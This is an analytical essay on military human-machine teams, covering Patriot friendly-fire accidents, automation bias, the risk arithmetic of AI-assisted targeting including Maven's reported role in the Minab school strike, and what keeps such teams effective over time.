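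The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado fitted the rules. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

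*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units used Patriot after the Tornado's loss. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance. The units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order was enough to make it fire, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

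An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, and that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot worked in much more crowded skies, and its automatic mode gave operators few points where they could influence a decision.

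The Army had also grown confident after using Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley says it then reduced crews' training and experience. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

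These numbers show why calibrated trust is difficult. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. An operator who knew that Patriot almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile could still trust it far too much when it reported a missile. The operator needed to know how often such a report was true when there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

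The Air Force may have overcorrected in response to the accidents. After the second one, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### Testing the remedies

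The most common proposal is to have the machine explain its output. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that explanations work better when operators also get feedback on their decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the best designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the operator something to check, such as an image of the supposed launcher. A sentence saying that the object resembles a launcher mostly repeats the machine's conclusion.

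Confidence displays would show how likely each of a machine's answers is to be correct. The cadets' response to the "thoroughly tested" label suggests that some users would act on such information. But the label described the adviser's testing in general, and the advice was equally accurate with either label, so relying on the label could not have improved anyone's results. The confidence scores also have to be accurate. If Patriot had shown a score that ignored the number of friendly aircraft nearby, the crew might have become more confident in a false alarm.

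Another remedy is to make operators commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, and wrong advice still changed some answers, including an estimated 18% among the young public sample. The remedy may still help a good deal, but measuring its effect would require a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Committing first also takes time and requires an operator who can do the task unaided, so it suits a planning staff better than a missile crew with one minute to decide.

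Training on known failures has a mixed record. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shoot-downs to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for. Hawley wanted longer training built around difficult and varied cases, because crews who learn by rote become as brittle as the software. The Army had not adopted the new approaches researchers recommended, so their effect on Patriot crews was unknown.

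A forced pause can help too, but the F-18 case shows how it can go wrong. Putting the launchers on standby gave commanders time for a second look. It also gave "ready" a dangerous new meaning, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure. Armed forces need to test such safeguards with real crews, as they would any other change to the system.

To address problems found in their case studies, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design across upgrades, and regular reviews of the policies that govern automated systems. But case studies can't show how much these measures would reduce misplaced reliance. The Vincennes accident happened even though the Navy already put more weight on human decisions than the Army did with Patriot.

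### Whether training or better machines will solve the problem

Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The cadets' results fit this view. Hawley is more pessimistic, and no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. In 2004 a general asked Army researchers how to make operators vigilant at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to ask people to sustain this kind of vigilance.

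Both may be right, because operators fail for different reasons. Training can correct a false belief, such as the belief that Patriot was always right, but it can do much less about the limits of human attention. If most wrong acceptances come from false beliefs, better training should prevent many of them. If they come mainly from boredom and overload, the military has to change the job, for example by giving each operator fewer machines or shorter shifts.

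Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* disputes the view that better machines will make the problem go away. It argues that the most important dangers come from how people and machines interact, above all from over-reliance. But better machines can reduce the total number of errors even if they make people complacent. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a careful operator catches 60 of them, leaving 40. If a better machine makes only ten errors and its complacent operator catches one, nine remain, so the second team is much safer even though its operator adds almost nothing.

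An enemy will look for ways to make the more reliable machine fail. If a new decoy causes it to make 200 errors in 1,000 cases and the operator still catches only one in ten, 180 errors remain. A careful operator who catches six in ten would leave 80. A military that buys a more reliable machine should therefore not assume that its operators will notice when the machine stops being reliable.

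## Whether a team reduces risk

A human-machine team's mistakes can kill its own members, other friendly troops or civilians, and can draw more countries into a war. A team can lower one of these risks while raising another, so testing the claim that such teams "reduce risk" requires knowing which risk it refers to.

### Whose risk

During Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, the US Air Force sent MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones, within reach of Iranian missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, written early in the war, credited the drones with helping to keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. When Iran destroys a Reaper, the drone's operators are safe on the ground elsewhere. But a commander who has no pilot at risk may order attacks that would otherwise look too dangerous, and so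 expose more civilians to harm. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns that AI may lower the practical and political barriers to using force.

Speed can likewise both reduce risk and add to it. Destroying a missile launcher sooner protects the troops it would have fired at, but leaves less time to check that the target isn't a friendly unit. The Patriot accidents of 2003 illustrate this risk. Friendly fire also destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, though all six crew members ejected safely (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The incident shows that friendly fire is still a danger, though not that AI was involved.

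The effect on escalation is harder to predict. Losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a pilot, but the government may send a drone where it would never have sent a pilot. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike on the right target can still split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, and an assessor who counts only mistaken strikes would miss that harm.

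### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

Suppose people working alone make 100 strike decisions in a month and get 4% of them wrong. With targeting software, they get 2% wrong but make 400 decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises from four to eight, although each decision is half as likely to be wrong.

Expected harm is the number of decisions (*N*) times the error rate (*e*) times the average harm per error (*s*):

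expected harm = *N* × *e* × *s*

If people alone make 100 strike decisions with a 4% error rate, they make four errors. A human-machine team that makes 400 decisions with a 2% error rate makes eight. If errors are equally severe, the team needs a quarter of the original error rate, or 1%, to avoid adding to the harm, because it makes four times as many decisions. But severity can change the result. If each wrong strike by the people alone kills three civilians on average, their four errors kill 12. If the team uses smaller munitions and each of its errors kills one on average, its eight errors kill eight.

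The result also depends heavily on what would have happened to the other 300 targets without the software. The table assumes three deaths per error throughout.

| | People alone, 100 decisions | Team, 400 decisions | People alone, 400 decisions over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Expected wrong strikes | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Expected civilian deaths from them | 12 | 24 | 48 |

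If the people would have attacked the same 400 targets without the software, only more slowly, the software halves the number of deaths. If they would never have attacked the other 300, it doubles the number. People who disagree about AI targeting may be making different assumptions about which targets would have been attacked without it.

A low error rate doesn't rule out high civilian casualties, because armed forces knowingly accept some civilian deaths when they attack the right target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites reports that Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. After a change like that, a team could kill more civilians than before even if it never misidentified anyone.

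A legal standard based on error rates would not account for any of this. According to Just Security, a 2026 bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if their error rate was no higher than that of human operators. A weapon with the 2% rate above would meet that condition even if it doubled the number of wrong strikes. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill kept the ban and dropped the waiver.

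### When every unit makes the same mistake

Software also makes errors more likely to happen together. Suppose 20 units each identify one building of an unusual type, and each has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If the units judge independently, there is about a one in three chance that at least one makes the mistake, and practically no chance that all of them do. If they all run the same software, and it treats every such building alike, there is a 2% chance that all 20 get it wrong. The expected number of errors is 0.4 in both cases, but 20 wrong strikes are a realistic risk only with the shared software.

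Units that share software also can't reliably check each other's work. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Maven Smart System has over 50,000 users, and discussed scaling this kind of AI-enabled warfare to more than three million. However, engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere at once if somebody notices it.

A House bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This could catch a model's own mistakes, but it would not help if both sources relied on the same outdated record.

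### AI in Operation Epic Fury

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military used Maven in the campaign. The system, built by Palantir, gathered surveillance data on one screen and helped identify targets, find the unit best placed to attack each one, and choose the weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had been part of the system since late 2024. Commanders could use it to list targets such as missile batteries or radar stations, rank them by importance, and get new lists once damage reports came in.

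Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents for Maven. According to a Pentagon official's sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, a government version of xAI's Grok also contributed to Maven workflows used to attack 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but says elsewhere in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. These figures presumably refer to different steps of the process.

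None of these figures is an error rate. Just Security reports that 1,000 targets a day was ten times what the military could process before Maven. If all the additional strikes happened only because of the software, the error rate would have had to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong strikes constant. The public does not know whether it did. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time, but we can't infer much about the 2026 system from results that old.

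### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed it to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports.

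There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. In March, an unnamed US official said a preliminary American assessment had also found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). But by early July the Trump administration still had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026).

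The school stood beside, or within, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Most accounts agree that American targeting records were out of date. Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven in the campaign.

The claims about what Maven did at Minab are less certain. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, but they did not claim that the software ordered the strike. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg also found that specialists in civilian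 harm had not assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people. They said the compound was probably on a target list the military had built over decades, and that analysts had missed the new walls and entrance as well as public information about the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places the strike alongside earlier American ones, including a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

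Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have left the old label on the site, and Maven may have recommended the site because of that label. In that case the original error was human, and the software passed it on to people who were too ready to accept it.

It is still unknown whether the military would have attacked the school without Maven. AI probably contributed little to the deaths if the site was already due for attack on the first day, but much more if Maven moved it up from a long list of possible targets. It is also unclear whether a language model processed the site's record, or how long anyone spent checking it. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, while The Decoder reports a different failure, that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

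Much of this could be learned from Maven's records if they show when the site entered the list, how the system ranked it, how old the underlying intelligence was, and who opened the file. According to Common Dreams, Democratic members of Congress asked in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

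### The claim that AI saved aircraft

In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that an AI tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days of the same war. According to Air Force Times (2026), Top Secret intelligence about threats used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a crew because people had to process it first. Nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, with people on the loop.

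This could plausibly save aircraft, since a mobile missile launcher can move and fire within 20 minutes. But Conley gave no number for aircraft saved and did not describe the data behind the claim. The general's written testimony (Conley, 2026, *Statement for the Record*) acknowledges combat losses but also gives no number for aircraft saved.

To confirm that a warning saved an aircraft, an assessor would need to know that the aircraft was heading into danger, that the crew changed course because of the warning, and that the old process would have delivered the warning too late. Flight records, message logs and data on Iranian radars and missiles could show this for individual cases. They might also show false warnings that sent crews towards other threats.

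The assessor could then compare losses per flight hour with and without the tool. Crews had it from the first day of the war, so there is no earlier wartime period to compare with, but times when the tool was out of service might do instead. A fall in losses alone would not show that the tool reduced risk, because American strikes were also destroying Iran's air defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) raises the question of whether losses reflect changes in the threat.

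Even the number of Reapers lost is uncertain. Air Force Times cites reports of about 24 destroyed, while Defence24 gives about 42 by early May. The second figure may be a mix-up, because the congressional researchers also listed 42 aircraft of all types as lost or damaged, according to The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026).

Even if Conley is right, the tool's success would be weak evidence of Maven's effect on civilians. The tool protected American aircraft, and a mistaken warning would usually waste some of a crew's time or fuel, not destroy a school.

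### Whether AI-assisted teams can protect civilians better

The best argument that AI reduces risk is that it can check far more information than people can. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Palantir has software that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a user-chosen distance of a proposed target. The software always checks the military's no-strike list, and users choose any additional data. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir also wants AI to search aid workers' reports, photographs and social media for signs of civilians.

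A search like that might have saved the children in Minab. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Software could repeat such a search for every target on the morning of an attack, a task that people would find tedious and could easily skip. But a search of the no-strike list alone would miss the school if nobody had added it.

Critics worry that the military will use AI mainly to attack faster. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, but she said its speed is in tension with the need to assess the human environment thoroughly. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

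Extra time can let a crew find a safer option. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was protecting a convoy under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. Bombing the buildings would have been lawful, but Cantwell and another pilot feared for civilians nearby and saw that the enemy fire was doing little damage. They held back, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived and destroyed the firing positions. Waiting would have been a worse choice if soldiers had been dying.

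A team can work fast and still check its targets, though. At three minutes each, a final look at 1,000 targets takes 50 staff-hours, which a few officers could cover in a day by working in shifts. A thorough study of who uses each building would take much longer. If it took five hours per target, 1,000 targets would need 5,000 staff-hours, or 625 people each working one eight-hour shift. Staff can do much of this work before a war, but the results go out of date. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* also cites reports that the military added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

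AI can reduce that workload, and commanders can use the time saved for better checks or for more strikes. Summers wants governments to redesign oversight so that the technology that speeds up targeting also improves the checks on it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the US military did nearly the opposite before Minab, producing target lists faster while cutting the staff who assessed civilian harm. AI-assisted teams could probably protect civilians better than people alone, but there is no good evidence that they did so in Epic Fury.

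Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula doubts that these civilian-protection tools would help much in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article thought that such speed would put civilians at much higher risk, and that even small improvements would be worth making.

### What an assessor would need to count

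Near misses are proposals that passed at least one check before somebody stopped them, such as a planned strike on a building that an analyst recognised as a school an hour beforehand. There should be many more near misses than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. But a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

A count of overridden proposals needs a sample of accepted ones beside it. Otherwise, the errors that everybody missed would stay hidden.

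Civilian harm is harder to count because the count depends on who investigates. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing it. Fewer investigators will confirm fewer deaths, which could make a team look safer when nothing has improved. Outside groups can fill part of the gap. Newswav reports that an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian killed in a series of airstrikes acknowledged to have used AI.

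Both chambers' drafts of the 2026 defense bill would create systems for recording AI incidents. But in the Senate proposals that Just Security reviewed, most reporting requirements covered technical failures, and few specifically covered civilian harm or overreliance on machines. A record of technical failures might omit Minab if Maven worked as designed but used an old label.

Finally, the assessor needs a comparison period with similar targets, rules and civilian density. Afghanistan is a poor match for Epic Fury. Early in that war, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb, according to Deptula, so lower civilian casualties there could reflect stricter rules more than the absence of AI. It would be better to compare units in the same campaign that received the software at different times. The results should include civilian deaths per strike, total deaths,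 and the number of strikes that would not have happened without the software. Serious errors may be too rare for a short comparison to detect.

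## What makes a team sustainable

Sustainability is a team's ability to maintain its performance and safety through changes in its people and software. A team that performs well and makes few serious mistakes in its first month may no longer do so in its sixth, when its operators are tired, several of them are new and the supplier has changed the software.

This is a working definition, because researchers have not agreed on one. The National Academies committee listed "team sustainability" among its metrics for human-AI teams in 2022 but did not define it, and otherwise treated sustainability as a property of equipment, such as how reliable and easy to maintain it is. The closest concept in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, is "team viability", which covers members' rapport and their commitment to working together again. Researchers usually measure it by asking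 people whether they are satisfied and would keep using the AI. The review found that studies use the answers to judge whether a system is usable, not whether the team would last. Satisfaction is also a doubtful measure for a weapon crew, because operators may be very satisfied with a machine they have stopped checking.

It seems more useful to list what can wear a team down and measure each part separately.

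| Part | How the team gets worse | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Tired operators check less carefully | Share of errors corrected at the start and end of a shift |
| Skill | Operators stop practising what the machine does for them | Scores on tasks without the machine |
| Updates | The machine starts to fail in unfamiliar ways | Right answers lost in the update, and the team's recovery time |
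| Replacements | New members don't know the machine's weaknesses | Time until the team returns to its old score |
| Machines | Losses outpace deliveries and repairs | Share of machines fit for use, and the team's score with those left |
| Suppliers | A company changes, restricts or withdraws its product | How long the team can work without the company |
| Communications | People lose contact with the machine | Share of normal performance that remains |

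Averaging these into one score would be a mistake, because a unit with plenty of spare drones but nobody trained to fly them can't do its job.

### Endurance

The invented team with the 90% accurate machine scored 96.1% when its operator corrected 70% of the machine's errors and spoiled 1% of its right answers. If fatigue cuts the share of errors corrected to 20%, the team's accuracy falls to 91.1%, barely above the machine alone. If the tired operator also spoils 3% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 89.3%, below the machine alone.

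The best recent military evidence is more reassuring, at least for a single night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. They searched sonar images of the seabed for possible threats, and in most sessions software circled suspected targets, sometimes wrongly. With the software, they found 79.4% of the main targets when rested and 78.3% the next morning. They rejected 73% of the software's false cues when rested and 77% after the night awake, so, unlike in the invented example, the share of errors they corrected did not fall.

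They did get worse at judging their own work. A score for how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.75 to 0.70, and they became more confident in their false alarms. They also trusted the software less, although it had not changed. In real missions, the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat, so a tired crew could find as many targets as before and still cause worse decisions later.

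Smith and colleagues did not test tired operators without the software, so we can't tell whether it protected their performance. It made almost no difference to rested operators, who found 78.7% of targets without it. Practice may also have hidden some of the effects of fatigue, since participants took 103 minutes per session at first and 73 by the end. The participants also lost only one night of sleep in a laboratory, which is much easier than weeks of broken sleep in a war.

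Operators can lose focus even when they have slept. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* summarises Mackworth's classic experiments, in which people watching a simulated radar display for rare signals became markedly less accurate within the first 30 minutes. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the decline does not always appear and may be clearer in group averages than in individuals. A rule that everyone must change places after half an hour would therefore suit some operators better than others.

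Evidence on longer shifts comes mostly from civil aviation. *Organizational Risk Factors for Aircrew Health* cites a study that linked pilots' working days of 10 to 12 hours to a 66% higher risk of accidents, and days of 13 hours or more to 4.62 times the risk. Drone crews and targeting staff do different work, so the figures may not apply to them, but they are a good reason for armed forces to record how long people have been on duty when errors occur.

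Sensors are a less certain guide to when someone needs a rest. In a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots, described in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, brain, heart and skin measurements explained only 2.2% of the variation in how hard the pilots felt they were working. The US Air Force has published no workload figures from its DASH experiments. It is probably better to measure errors directly, by mixing cases with known answers into a shift and comparing the error rate in the first hour with that in the last.

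### Skill

Sleep relieves fatigue but does not restore skills lost through lack of practice. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who approve an agent's requests all day stop paying close attention to them, and people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skills they need to supervise the agent.

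Most of their evidence comes from civilian work, such as programming and writing. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns of the same "deskilling" in officers who depend on AI-generated plans but gives no measurements. Patriot crews are a military example of skills fading from disuse. Their ability to track aircraft weakened while they concentrated on missiles, though automation was only part of the cause.

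A team's results can hide a loss of skill. Suppose the analyst who found 70 of 100 missile launchers alone and 85 with software still finds 85 with it a year later, but only 55 without it. Nobody will notice until the software fails. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that measures of trust and reliance may miss this too, because they record how people use the AI and not what they can still do without it. In a medical experiment that de Jong cites, access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them. This suggests that people do not automatically learn much from working with a good machine, though it does not show that the physicians lost skill.

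Regular practice without the machine is the obvious remedy, and Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. A less demanding option is to build practice into the work. Australian artillery units use computers to generate firing data, but require an independent manual check against maps before they fire, which catches errors and maintains the manual skill. Armed forces would have to protect such checks from pressure to go faster, since de Jong warns that workplaces that reward speed will struggle to justify them. Users may also learn to click through prompts to stop and think.

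The skills worth protecting are those people need to notice the machine's mistakes or to carry on without it. An army can accept the loss of other skills. For example, few officers need to remember how to do a calculation by hand if another computer can do it.

### Updates

An update that makes a machine more accurate can make its team less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but it makes its errors on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

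In an experiment to test this, online workers decided whether invented objects were defective. An AI gave advice that was right 80% of the time, and workers could accept it or pay for a correct answer. A wrong decision cost four times what a right one earned, so workers did well only if they learned which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When the update moved the errors to different objects, teams did worse than they would have with the old version until workers learned the new pattern.

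Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the new version gets right everything the old version did. Suppose the invented team's supplier improves its machine from 90% to 95% accuracy. Over the same 2,000 proposals, errors fall from 200 to 100, but all 100 are in cases that the old version got right. The new version has kept 1,700 of the old version's 1,800 right answers, so its compatibility score is about 0.94. The score is high, but the operator has no experience of these errors. If the operator corrects only 10% of them and still spoils 1% of the right answers, team accuracy falls from 96.1% to about 94.6%.

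The effect could be larger in practice. When Bansal and colleagues retrained ordinary prediction models on much more data, the new versions kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' right answers, depending on the task and type of model. They also found that developers can penalise new errors during training, which often improves compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy.

The experiment's stakes and tasks were small, and workers learned after every round whether they had been right. Soldiers in combat may not get such feedback, so their teams could take longer to recover. Their systems may also change more often. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, added features while units were fighting and delivered updates in days instead of months.

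Freezing the software would avoid these surprises but create others. The National Academies committee warned of "concept drift", in which the world changes and a model's training no longer fits it. A program that learned to recognise tanks in one region may fail in another, or after the enemy changes its camouflage. The committee wanted users to test each update before release. It also wanted the Air Force to create an AI maintenance workforce that would watch for drift and decide when to retrain a model. If a unit knows what an update has changed, it can warn its operators what to watch for.

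### Replacements, machines and suppliers

People who have worked with a machine for months know things about it that aren't in any manual. They may know, for example, that it mistakes wet roads for rivers. When they leave, the team loses that knowledge. A unit can slow the loss by keeping a record of the machine's failures and having newcomers work through them. It can also measure how long a crew with a new member takes to return to its previous score.

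The supply of experienced replacements may also shrink. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander of US Army Cyber Command, claims that an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The command gives each agent the same work role as a human, has it check in with human staff daily, and lets a board decide which tasks agents may do unsupervised. If agents take over most junior work, the command will need another way to train the people who will sit on that board in ten years.

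Machines need replacing as well. Rickli and colleagues' figure of over 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost in a month is more than 330 a day. Suppose a unit starts with 20 drones, loses five a week and receives four. After two weeks it still has 18 and seems to be coping, but after 17 weeks it has three. If the replacements carry different sensors or software, each delivery is also a kind of update.

Dependence on suppliers poses a similar risk. A company can raise its prices, go bankrupt, drop an old version or restrict how customers use its model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the last of these risks is real. Switching to a competitor's model is the most drastic kind of update because the new model may share few of the old one's weaknesses. An armed force can learn much more about its exposure by running an exercise with a substitute model and counting the days until crews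 regain their normal accuracy than by checking that it has a second contract.

### When the link fails

Teams differ in whether they can keep working without communications. If a planning agent runs in a distant data centre, the staff officer loses it when the connection fails and must fall back on a smaller local model or pencil and paper. An artillery crew that still checks its firing data by hand is better placed to keep working.

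A drone may keep operating without its crew, as the wingman did when it lost its link. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, describes an invented case in which an operator lets a drone finish its attack on an armoured vehicle by itself because jamming is likely. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and the operator's workload rises just when she can do least. She learns of the hit only because a teammate is watching through a second drone.

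An exercise can test this by cutting the link without warning. The assessor should record how much of the job the team still completes, whether the machine stays within its orders, and how quickly the people regain an accurate picture of the situation once the link returns. The second drone in the TAID case suggests that giving the crew another way to see what happened would be a cheap improvement.

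### The people and their profession

Drone operators are physically safe from most of what they watch, but watching it can still harm them. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, a study of Israeli drone operators, reports that they see dead bodies on their screens, sometimes several times during their service. The distance between a quiet control room and the battlefield can also cause stress and a sense of helplessness.

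Moral injury is the lasting distress of people who believe they did, or failed to prevent, something deeply wrong. AI could make it more likely by leaving people responsible for attacks they barely influenced. The TAID Working Group warns that if a drone on full automation killed friendly troops, its operator could become a "2nd victim", with post-traumatic stress and a lifelong sense of responsibility. It recommends that armed forces treat such an accident as a shared responsibility instead of blaming the operator. But AI could also reduce distress by preventing mistakes or keeping people out of the field. There is little evidence on which effect is larger, so armed forces should track operators' health with confidential surveys, including after they leave the service, because the worst affected may otherwise be missing from the data.

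*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* argues that AI adds to military officers' expertise without replacing its core. Officers would need to understand algorithms as well as tactics, and some would become "AI officers", who supervise algorithmic decisions. Australia, Britain and the United States introduced this role in trials. The article also calls for training in which software makes plausible but flawed recommendations, so that officers get used to rejecting them.

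This attractive picture depends on how officers spend their days. An officer who mostly approves a machine's proposals gets little practice in judgement, whatever the role is called in doctrine. A profession also regulates itself, and its members can set sensible limits on AI only if enough of them can still tell when the work has been done badly.

### Whether this is only logistics and training

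A sceptic might object that armies have always dealt with tired soldiers, broken machines, unreliable suppliers and new recruits. On this view, "sustainability" is a new name for logistics and training, and a separate criterion would only add paperwork.

Existing staffs already count spare parts and plan shifts, and they should keep doing so for human-machine teams. But their methods assume that equipment stays roughly the same until somebody visibly replaces it. A crew that receives a new vehicle can see that it is new and gets time to learn it. An AI teammate can look the same after an update but make different mistakes. A human unit usually replaces its members a few at a time, whereas one update to the Maven Smart System could change the teammate of more than 50,000 users overnight.

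Older software also changed with upgrades, so AI systems differ from it partly in degree. Ordinary logistics lacks a record of which mistakes a crew has learned to catch and whether the next version will still make them. Armed forces could add that record to their existing maintenance and training systems without creating a new bureaucracy.

### Following the same teams for months

Short trials miss most of these effects because the effects take longer to develop. Nobody's skills fade in a two-week DASH event, and hardly anyone leaves. Participants are fresh, the developers are nearby to fix problems, and everyone knows when the event will end. Most of the research consists of single-session studies, which are even shorter.

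Which team design looks better can change within a few weeks. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. Teams whose AI played a supportive role rated their collaboration lower at first than teams whose AI played a "cognitive" role, but higher by the end. These ratings reflect students' perceptions, not military performance, but a one-day trial would have favoured the design that students rated lower by the end.

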